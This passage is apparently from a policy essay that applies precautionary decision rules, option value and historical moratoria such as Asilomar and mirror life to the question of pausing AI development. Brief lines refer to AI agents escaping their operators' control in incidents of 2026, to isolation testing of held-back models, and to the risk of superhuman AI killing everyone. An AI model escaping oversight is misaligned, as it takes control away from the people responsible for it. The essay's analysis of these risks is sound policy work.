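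Forecasters' skill at estimating the probability of rare catastrophes is hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The first estimate implies about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about a 99 percent chance. Ten such years would therefore give an observer almost no reason to prefer either forecaster. Forecasters can show their skill on common events, but that skill may not carry over to very rare ones.

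Narayanan and Kapoor add the political objection that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's hunch, even an expert's, isn't such a reason. They favour measures that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates, such as making society more resilient.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts that the answers are only rough estimates, but argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that lets development proceed is also guessing how large the dangers and benefits are, perhaps without stating its assumptions. She also thinks the surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would have been a strong reason for reassurance if true. This is right, but it supports investigating the danger more than it supports any particular restriction.

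A better answer is to ask how much a measure must reduce the risk to pay for itself, and whether people who disagree about the danger could all believe in a reduction of that size. At $10 million each, 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion programme of testing and monitoring would break even if it lowered the risk of losing them all by about three in a million. If we treat the figures from the two sides of the institute's smaller project as chances that everyone dies, the sceptics, at 0.12 percent, would need to believe that the programme removed about one part in 400 of the danger. The worried group, at 20 percent, would need to believe that it removed about one part in 68,000. Both could reasonably support the programme without either having to persuade the other first.

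The same test gives a different result for a restriction that costs $1 trillion. To justify that cost, the restriction would have to remove about one part in 700 of the danger by the worried group's estimate, but a quarter of it by the sceptics'. The decision therefore depends on which estimate is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no available estimate is reliable enough to settle it. The test also assumes that the measure does not increase the risk. If a ban might let a more reckless developer take the lead, as in Clarke's dilemma, people may not know whether it raises or lowers the risk.

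## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government that trusts no estimate of a risk can still list what might happen and judge how good or bad each outcome would be. Some decision rules need only this information. Under the two best-known of these rules, a government facing a simple choice about AI should pause, but a small change to the list can reverse that recommendation.

### Maximin and minimax regret

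Suppose a government must either let developers proceed with a powerful AI system or make them pause. The system is either benign or dangerous, and nobody can say how likely each is. The values in this table are invented, and zero means no change.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1020 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

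Under maximin, the government compares only the worst outcomes. Proceeding could yield −1000 and pausing never yields less than 20, so it should pause.

Under *minimax regret*, the government chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between what it yields and the best that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If AI is benign, a government that pauses gets 20 when it could have had 100, a regret of 80. If AI is dangerous, a government that proceeds gets −1000 when it could have had 20, a regret of 1020. The government therefore again chooses the pause.

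Someone who trusted an estimate of the chance of danger would compare expected results. Proceeding does better on average if that chance is below 80 in 1,100, or about 7.3 percent. Maximin and minimax regret favour the pause whatever the chance is, as long as danger is counted among the possible outcomes.

In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword defend a rule much like minimax regret for regulators who can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Under this rule, regulators should compare the harm they fear with the benefit they would give up needlessly if the harm was never coming, and act if the harm would be worse than losing the benefit. They agree with critics of the precautionary principle that officials must weigh the value of whatever they restrict.

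Maximin ignores that value, so the two rules can conflict. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* notes that both have been proposed as readings of the precautionary principle. If a benign system were worth 2,000 instead of 100, the greatest regret from pausing would be 1,980, and minimax regret would favour proceeding, but maximin would still favour the pause.

But minimax regret has an odd fault of its own, because a proposal that the government rejects can change its choice between the other options. Adding a crash programme worth 2,000 if AI is benign and −5,000 if it is dangerous to the original table raises the best result with benign AI to 2,000. The greatest regret is then 1,900 for proceeding, 1,980 for pausing and 5,020 for the crash programme, so the government would switch from pausing to proceeding.

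### A rival who does not pause

In the first table, nobody builds the system if the government pauses. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the system would be benign if a careful developer built it, but a less careful rival builds a dangerous version during the pause.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Careless rival is ready | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
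| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 | 1020 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | −1000 | −1000 | 1100 |

Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. If the government breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, it should proceed, because 100 is better than 20. Minimax regret also narrowly favours proceeding.

These verdicts depend on finer estimates of catastrophe than anyone can make. Maximin would favour the pause again if the rival's disaster were valued at −999 instead of −1000, and minimax regret would do so if the disaster were less bad than −920.

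Treating all the possibilities as equally likely does not help. With two possibilities, proceeding has an expected result of −450 and pausing has 20, so pausing is better. Adding a third possibility changes the results to about −267 for proceeding and −320 for pausing, which makes proceeding better. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this way of assigning probabilities essentially arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the chances have no reason to think they are equal.

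The third column puts Clarke's dilemma into numbers. A verified pause that the rival also joined would avoid the dilemma, but the government cannot use any decision rule to find out whether the rival would agree.

### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only in special circumstances. Sunstein repeats his example, in which option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the chances, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of a bullet.

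Gardiner took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives could have outcomes that they find unacceptable.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Some economists deny that people are ever unable to assign probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal what they expect. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet dogs still face real uncertainty. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though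 nobody would think of acting on it.

Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because officials can usually say that a probability lies within some range. If informed people agreed that the probability of danger from AI was between 10 and 40 percent, pausing would have the better expected result in the first table throughout that range, and if they agreed on 0.1 to 5 percent, proceeding would. They wouldn't need maximin in either case. But experts' estimates lie on both sides of the 7.3 percent at which the two options break even, so the first condition seems to hold well enough.

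Gardiner's second condition is the most contested. He thought climate change met it, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, especially compared with the possible damage. Sunstein finds this implausible, since higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. He also says that eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Those gains might matter a great deal to someone with an incurable disease.

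A defender of the pause could say that it only postpones the gains, so the guaranteed minimum is worth much more than the table suggests. This is a good reply if the pause is short and people can be confident that it will end. A defender could also say that any gain is small next to extinction, but then the condition would hold for every technology that might conceivably end humanity, however useful, and would no longer exclude anything. Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that people can do without detailed models when the upside is relatively small and the downside has no limit. Advanced AI does not fit this description, because its supporters and many of its critics expect a large upside.

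Extinction clearly meets the third condition. But the cautious option guarantees a minimum only if it has no unacceptable outcome of its own. A pause by one country fails this test if a careless rival is ready to take over.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept the fourth condition, that only realistic possibilities justify precaution. Sunstein points out that people must know an outcome's probability is very low to dismiss it as unrealistic, yet the first condition supposes that they lack such knowledge. Gardiner could reply that people sometimes know that one threat is negligible but have no idea how likely another is. Agents that escape their operators' control are probably realistic enough to count, given the incidents of 2026, and so is a rival that ignores a pause.

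Gardiner's conditions therefore give only weak support to halting AI development. They fit much better when developers would give up little, as with a month of safety tests before a release. Sunstein finds the argument almost trivial in such cases, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* objects to the whole approach, arguing that no single rule captures the varied ways people take care. Its examples are navigators' practices.

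### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejected the strong version of the principle as paralysing. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defended a narrower version, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Sunstein gave three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the size of the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign the probabilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires.

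In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most cases, because it is likely to make people worse off. The exceptions include catastrophes so bad that an ordinary calculation would justify action, and cases in which nobody can assign probabilities.

One of Sunstein's reasons for not always following maximin is that it can lead people to give up a great deal to avoid a slightly worse outcome. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, with no known probabilities. A government that followed maximin would ban it, although a rich country could easily bear the loss. Sunstein would have officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

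His second reason is that maximin could use up a society's money. A country might face 20 hazards that could be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and another 20 that are merely very bad, some of them 90 percent likely. If it spent heavily on each possible catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the disasters that are almost certain. Sunstein also warns that regulators who remove the worst case may remove the best one too, because a technology with an uncertain chance of a catastrophe may also have an uncertain chance of what he calls a miracle.

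He rejects a common objection from economists, that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. The objection assumes that people know the odds. If you did know that an option had a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster, it would be absurd to think only about the disaster.

Sunstein offers no formula for the hardest cases. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures turn out to be excessive. AI is one of his examples. This leaves the main dispute open, because people who oppose a pause usually think waiting to learn more is prudent.

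### Peterson's claim that precautionary rules are incoherent

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have "fatal" outcomes, his term for any outcome below some cut-off. He tried to prove that the principle conflicts with other requirements that a reasonable decision-maker should accept, not that it contradicts itself. His proofs rely only on judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, so they do not need numerical probabilities.

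Peterson's first theorem concerns a rule under which two options are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two AI policies each carry a 10 percent chance of a fatal outcome. The first carries a 9 percent chance of a million deaths and a 1 percent chance of extinction, while the second carries a 1 percent chance of a million deaths and a 9 percent chance of extinction. Under the rule, the policies are equally good. But Peterson also requires that, other things being equal, an option is better if the worse outcome is less likely, which makes the first policy better. An advocate of precaution can avoid this contradiction fairly easily by no longer requiring that options equally likely to be fatal be equally good.

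The second theorem is harder to avoid. It has four requirements, which cannot all hold:

- *Precaution*: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither chance is negligible, people should prefer the other option.
- *The Archimedean condition*: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
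- *Dominance*: people should not prefer an option that never does better than another, whatever happens.
- *Total order*: people can rank all the options consistently.

The trouble comes from the first two. For example, a cautious policy might have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a 9 percent chance of curing most diseases and a 90 percent chance of modest progress. A bolder policy might have a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, an 88 percent chance of the cures and a 10 percent chance of modest progress. If one extra percentage point makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely, the precaution requirement rules out the bolder policy. Someone who allows trade-offs between risks and benefits may accept that policy or, if not, another with a similar extra risk.

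Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, gave three replies to Peterson. The first is that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes, but they often need precaution most when they cannot, as with the refrigerator coolants that thinned the ozone layer.

His second reply is that the Archimedean condition treats fatal outcomes and ordinary benefits as comparable, which advocates of precaution deny. They regard fatal outcomes as so different in kind that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, so we should expect their principle to conflict with the condition.

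The third reply is a counterexample about a leaking nuclear plant. A repair team can use one of two methods, either of which might kill them. Suppose method X is fatal in eight different circumstances, each with a probability of about 4 percent, and method Y is fatal in one, with a probability of 10 percent. X is worse, because its total chance of killing the team is about 32 percent. But on Boyer-Kassem's reading, Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal case for each method, 4 percent against 10, and so favours X. If somebody describes the eight circumstances as one, it favours Y instead.

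Peterson thought his theorems could be extended to outcomes that people cannot compare in value. Boyer-Kassem doubted this in his rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart has since shown in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) that they can be.

Stewart assumes only that people can say which options in a given set are acceptable. They need not be able to rank every pair of options, or say which of any two events is more likely. Suppose officials care about health and liberty but cannot weigh one against the other. Option X is best for health and worst for liberty, Z is the reverse, and Y comes second on both. The officials might accept either X or Z and reject Y, without being able to say that X is better than Y.

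Both contradictions remain even on these weaker assumptions, and Stewart no longer needs dominance or total order. He also replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one, which requires only a single pair of options in which the option more likely to bring catastrophe is still acceptable. The benefits do not have to offset the extra risk exactly, so Steel's objection that nobody could find the exact balance no longer matters.

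This answers Boyer-Kassem's second reply. Stewart's version also seems to avoid the nuclear counterexample, because it adds together all the circumstances in which an option leads to its catastrophe. Stewart concedes only part of the first reply. He allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that the principle has any interesting use without a list.

Under conditions this weak, the theorem shows little more than that a rule with no exceptions cannot have an exception. It still creates a problem, because most people accept at least one exception. International flights make it more likely that a new disease will spread and kill millions, yet almost nobody would ban them for that reason. A person could consistently refuse all such trade-offs, but would have to give up much of ordinary life. The result therefore counts against precaution as an absolute rule. It does not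 show that pausing AI would be irrational, since a person who accepts the risk from flights may reject the risk from AI.

According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson himself suggests keeping the precautionary principle for deciding what to believe, not what to do. Officials would consider all the experts' views and would rather believe in a false danger than overlook a real one.

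### Combining expected value with caution

Stewart suggests a way to allow for both trade-offs and caution. Decision-makers start with all the sets of probabilities they consider permissible, and keep only the options that have the best expected result under at least one set. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected result is highest.

Suppose officials facing the choice in the first table think the chance of danger is between 1 and 20 percent. The expected result of proceeding ranges from 89 down to −120, while pausing always yields 20. Each option is best somewhere in the range, so both pass the first step. At the second step, the officials would choose the pause, because 20 is better than −120. If they had agreed on a range of 0.1 to 5 percent, the expected result of proceeding would be at least 45, so the pause would never be best and they would drop it at the first step.

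The rule also works better in the case of the careless rival. Suppose the chance of danger is again between 1 and 20 percent. If the chance of the rival is also between 1 and 20 percent, the lowest expected result is −120 for proceeding and −184 for pausing, so the officials should proceed. If the chance of the rival is at most 10 percent, the lowest expected result for pausing rises to −82, so they should pause. The decision now depends on the chance of the rival, which intelligence agencies and inspectors could investigate. But the officials still have to agree on the ranges, and whoever sets the upper limits strongly influences the answer.

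Strong supporters of precaution may prefer to reverse the order. Stewart describes work by the philosopher Paul Bartha and others in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise the expected result among the remaining options.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak separates two grounds for attending to the worst case. One is that people should assume unfavourable odds when they cannot tell what the odds are. The other is that they should give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Someone who accepts the second would still have a reason to be careful about AI even if researchers could reliably estimate the danger.

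### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave a moral reason to put the bad prognosis first. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had given people power over the whole future of humanity without the foresight to match it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may gamble with what is theirs, but the existence of humanity does not belong to any person or generation.
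2. Some technologies could destroy humanity, or the conditions for a genuinely human life, and nobody can predict their long-term effects reliably.
3. Humanity can survive without the improvements that these technologies promise.
4. When the forecasts conflict, people should therefore give more weight to the forecast of disaster than to the forecast of success.

Jonas linked this to what he called a "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and he thought people often discover what they value by imagining its loss. A person who pictures a world in which machines make every important decision may realise for the first time how much it matters that people decide things for themselves. Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine remote harms, because those who would suffer them are not yet alive to object, but he did not want people to panic.

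Jonas avoids some of the trouble with maximin because he does not say that the worst case should decide every choice. A patient may agree to a risky operation because the life at stake is their own, but that does not permit a company to risk everyone's life to cure diseases.

His third premise holds for luxuries, but it is weaker for AI, which might help prevent an engineered pandemic that could itself threaten humanity. Jonas allowed that people might stake everything to avert the greatest evil, though never to gain the greatest good. A developer who sincerely believed that a reckless rival was about to build a dangerous system could use this exception to justify building one first. Jonas gives a good reason not to gamble with humanity for profit or convenience, but his rule gives much less guidance when each side claims to be preventing a catastrophe.

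### Dupuy and the fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who drew on Jonas, argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying") that the obstacle to precaution is disbelief rather than ignorance. People often know that a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. In his view, it does not seem real enough to act on as long as they think of it as one possibility among many, yet after it has happened it seems to have been inevitable.

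Dupuy therefore proposed that people treat the catastrophe as their fate in order to avert it. They should imagine a fixed future in which it has happened and look back at what they could have done. He liked a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who don't listen, puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd he is grieving for them because they will die in the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that his prediction may become false.

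This is an obvious contradiction, because people cannot avert a catastrophe that is their fate. Dupuy tried to avoid it by leaving the future slightly uncertain. He argued that people should see the catastrophe as fated unless some accident prevents it, and that the small chance it will not happen keeps their efforts from being pointless. His model was nuclear deterrence. He thought the great powers kept the peace because nuclear war always seemed to lie ahead, and near misses kept this fear alive.

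The proposal has some psychological merit, since people do prepare better for what they can vividly imagine. But it could easily have the opposite effect. Some people who believe that disaster is certain will give up. In a race to build AI, a developer who thinks dangerous machines are inevitable may decide that it should build them first, which is the reasoning Glenn attributes to competing companies. A government that knowingly exaggerates the probability to motivate people risks losing their trust when they find out.

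### Warnings that work look false afterwards

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. Jonas anticipated this and thought it would be deeply unjust to mock those who had raised the alarm because things had turned out well, since their warning might be the reason. Read explains that the problem arises throughout human affairs because people respond to forecasts. A forecast can therefore bring about what it predicts or prevent it, and nobody can be sure beforehand which it will do.

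The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it can be to judge a warning afterwards. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some took this as proof that the repairs had worked. Others pointed out that countries that had done much less also had few serious failures. But those countries may have relied less on old software or benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

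Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real and people do nothing, there is a 90 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and a precaution cuts this to 10 percent. If ten years pass with no precaution and no disaster, the chance that the danger was real falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If ten years pass without a disaster while the precaution is in place, it falls only to about 9 percent. The absence of a disaster in that case is weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, so opponents cannot use it to show that the precaution was a waste of money.

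Supporters of a precaution cannot use years without a catastrophe to show that it worked, because no uneventful year could disprove their claim. People who warn about AI should therefore say in advance what evidence, short of a disaster, they would expect to see if they are right. A developer that holds back a model could let independent testers run it in isolation and record whether it tries to do what people feared. The record could not prove what the model would have done outside isolation, but it would give later critics evidence beyond the absence of a catastrophe.

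## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

A developer that holds back a model to test it gives up some income but may learn whether the model is dangerous. Economists studied this kind of trade-off in the 1970s in decisions about wild land. People can put off flooding an untouched valley for a reservoir, but once they flood it they can't restore the old valley. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should lean towards a choice they can reverse later, even if they don't mind taking risks. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

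### A two-period example

Suppose a company can launch a new technology in the first or second of two periods. With probability 0.9, the technology is safe and yields 100 in each period of use. Otherwise, it causes an irreversible disaster that costs 1,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 | 80 |
| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
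| Wait, learn nothing, launch anyway | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −10 |
| Never launch | No gain or loss | 0 |

If the company waits and learns the truth, it gives up one period of benefits, worth 90 on average, but avoids an expected loss of 100. The chance to wait is therefore worth 10. If it waits and learns nothing, it still gives up the 90 but doesn't avoid the loss, because it later takes the same risk for a smaller benefit.

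Delaying a technology is useful only if people learn more about it or make it safer in the meantime. Suppose engineers cannot find out whether the technology is dangerous but can improve it during the delay. They would have to cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to below about 1.8 percent for waiting to be better than launching immediately.

The test also has to be accurate. Suppose it passes every safe technology but also some dangerous ones. Waiting is then better than launching immediately only if the test catches more than 90 percent of the dangerous ones. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 70.

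The result also depends on the disaster being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a dangerous technology after only 200 of damage, launching now would be worth 160, while waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous would still be worth 90. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can later correct.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. Hahn responded in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* by asking, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wanted to know what alignment research must achieve before work resumes, and who would verify it. He wrote that without such conditions, a pause is merely a deferral. His complaint is fair, because a company that doesn't know what it is waiting for may well end up in the third row of the table.

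### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

The example has a single launch, but many dangers build up gradually with use. In such cases, people who expect to learn more may have reason to be less careful today. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a product that people consume in two periods and that may be toxic. The damage depends on how much has accumulated by the second period, as with carbon dioxide in the air. Between the periods, scientists learn more about how harmful the product is.

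The paper compares two societies that face the same danger on today's evidence, but only one expects its scientists to make progress. Should that society consume less now?

A society that expects to learn more about a product's risks has a reason to wait, because better knowledge will let it cut back by the right amount later. The paper calls this "learn then act". But the society also has a reason to cut back now, or "act then learn". It will consume heavily after good news and little after bad news, so its future is more uncertain. People often save more when their future is uncertain, and here saving means using less of the product now.

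The balance depends on people's *risk aversion*, which is how much they dislike gambles, and their *prudence*, which is how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Even then, they could prove this result only for certain preferences or certain kinds of risk, such as a danger that is either large or small.

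In the most familiar version of the model, the condition holds only for people who would accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth. Many people would refuse that bet. Accepting it requires risk aversion below 1 on the relevant measure, and econometric estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so the data do not show whether the condition holds.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. If people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, using less now leaves them more choices later. In one of the paper's simulations, better information cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4, and irreversibility brings it below 2. But if people are more risk-averse, the two effects can oppose each other, so the result is ambiguous.

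Precautions can also be irreversible. A country that buys pollution-control equipment and then learns that the damage is small cannot easily get its money back. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that, because of effects like this, the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty grows has a weak economic basis.

Anyone who argues for slowing AI down today because we may know more in five years also has to show that the steps people would take in those five years are hard to reverse. Models of this kind measure damage as lost consumption, so they are a better guide to AI's effects on jobs or schools than to extinction.

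### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to technologies like generative AI. They asked how fast an economy should adopt such a technology, and made these main assumptions:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one and can replace it in every sector.
- It may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen.
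- If the disaster comes, some sectors that use the technology cannot switch back.
- The damage grows with the technology's abilities.
- People become more confident as time passes without a disaster, however few sectors use the technology.

In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent. Society should therefore adopt the technology first where a disaster would do the least damage, and spread it to other sectors as a disaster seems less likely. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

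If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. The paper gives two reasons for the counterintuitive result that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also places more of the total benefit in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up relatively little of it. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

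The shorter of these delays depends partly on the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, which means early adopters would gain almost nothing. If it were already 50 percent better and improved by 2.6 percent a year, then under the paper's formula about 12 percent of sectors would adopt it immediately, and full adoption would take about 30 years instead of 40. At 3.8 percent a year, the same initial advantage would hardly matter, because only about 2 percent of sectors would adopt the technology immediately and full adoption would still take about 56 years.

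The model's more important assumption is that people learn as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation, which a few users can demonstrate, but much less so for a danger that appears only in systems more capable than any that exist. People would learn little about such a danger from ten years without incident using today's models. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might either increase the danger or teach people how to avoid it, but leave this to later work.

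The model also assumes that someone survives the disaster and can switch some sectors back, so it does not cover extinction. It concerns how widely people use a technology, whereas many proposals for AI would restrict which systems developers may train.

Its conclusion about companies probably holds more widely. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early, and perhaps in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI that fills it with disinformation, even if this harmed democracy. Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use in each sector according to the harm it could do to others, or keeping it out of the riskiest sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

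### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Biologists tried a deliberate delay soon after they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg's group feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread.

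About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger its physical barriers had to be, and some work required bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

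Researchers then tested some of the fears and found that the usual laboratory strain of gut bacteria was bad at colonising people. In another experiment, mice exposed to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less likely to catch the virus than mice exposed to the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and again in the early 1980s. By 1982 companies could sell human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

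James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. But the delay did little harm, since the moratorium lasted only about seven months. Scientists used that time mostly to design safeguards and learned little about the danger. The decisive evidence came afterwards, from contained experiments. This approach worked because scientists could test the feared organisms in small, contained steps, and because a rule that turned out to be too strict was easy to loosen.

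Asilomar is a weaker precedent for restraining companies, because there was hardly a biotechnology industry to restrain in 1974. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, co-founded Genentech only in 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with keeping research from outrunning safety, but adds that "commercial rivals rarely hold back".

### Mirror life

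A more recent case is the *mirror bacterium*, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things nearly always use the same one. Natural proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend heavily on molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it.

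In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded creating them as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. They thought the ability to make one was "at least a decade away". The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research.

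The campaign against mirror life grew in 2026. A Russian-language kz24.news article, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of possibly catastrophic spread. In July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. British scientific advisers were less certain about the danger, noting that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

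Restraint here means giving up relatively little, because the campaigners would still allow work on separate mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting medicines. Researchers can also study how immune systems respond to such molecules without building anything that reproduces. These studies can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because the best evidence about how a mirror bacterium behaves would come from making one, which the campaigners want to avoid. If the indirect evidence never becomes convincing, the delay will in effect be permanent.

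Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says the moratorium has held so far and gives five conditions for its success:

- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial money had gone into making the organisms.
- So few scientists worked on the subject that they could reach an agreement.
- No government was relying on winning a race to make one.
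- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

AI fails at least the second and fourth conditions, and experts, including the field's pioneers, disagree about the harm. The third condition may come closer to holding than it seems. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Reed, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow frontier development if they agreed to.

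The mirror-life moratorium has not been seriously tested, since nobody could have made a mirror organism by 2026. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing its creation is already proving harder than one might think. The case still shows that scientists can agree to stop before a valuable industry forms around a technology, an opportunity that developers of advanced AI no longer have.

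### Evidence that comes too late

The case for waiting assumes that the evidence can arrive before the irreversible step. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) doubts this for AI, because he expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause now. He estimates, without claiming precision, a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

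In the interview with Reed, Irving said that all the evidence about whether training methods work comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when systems become better than the people supervising them, and nobody has data from beyond that point. If an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but they may not get a second try after a serious failure to align a very powerful one.

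He gave a small example from his time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Researchers there had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. In this case the researchers could see the failure and correct it.

If Irving is right that the evidence will come too late, the option-value argument for delay is much weaker. In the two-period example, a company that can learn nothing and improve nothing does best by launching at once, which is worth 80. But with Irving's own estimate of a 50 percent chance of disaster, launching now is worth −400, so the company should hold back even if it expects to learn nothing. His case for a pause therefore depends mainly on how high he thinks the risk is.

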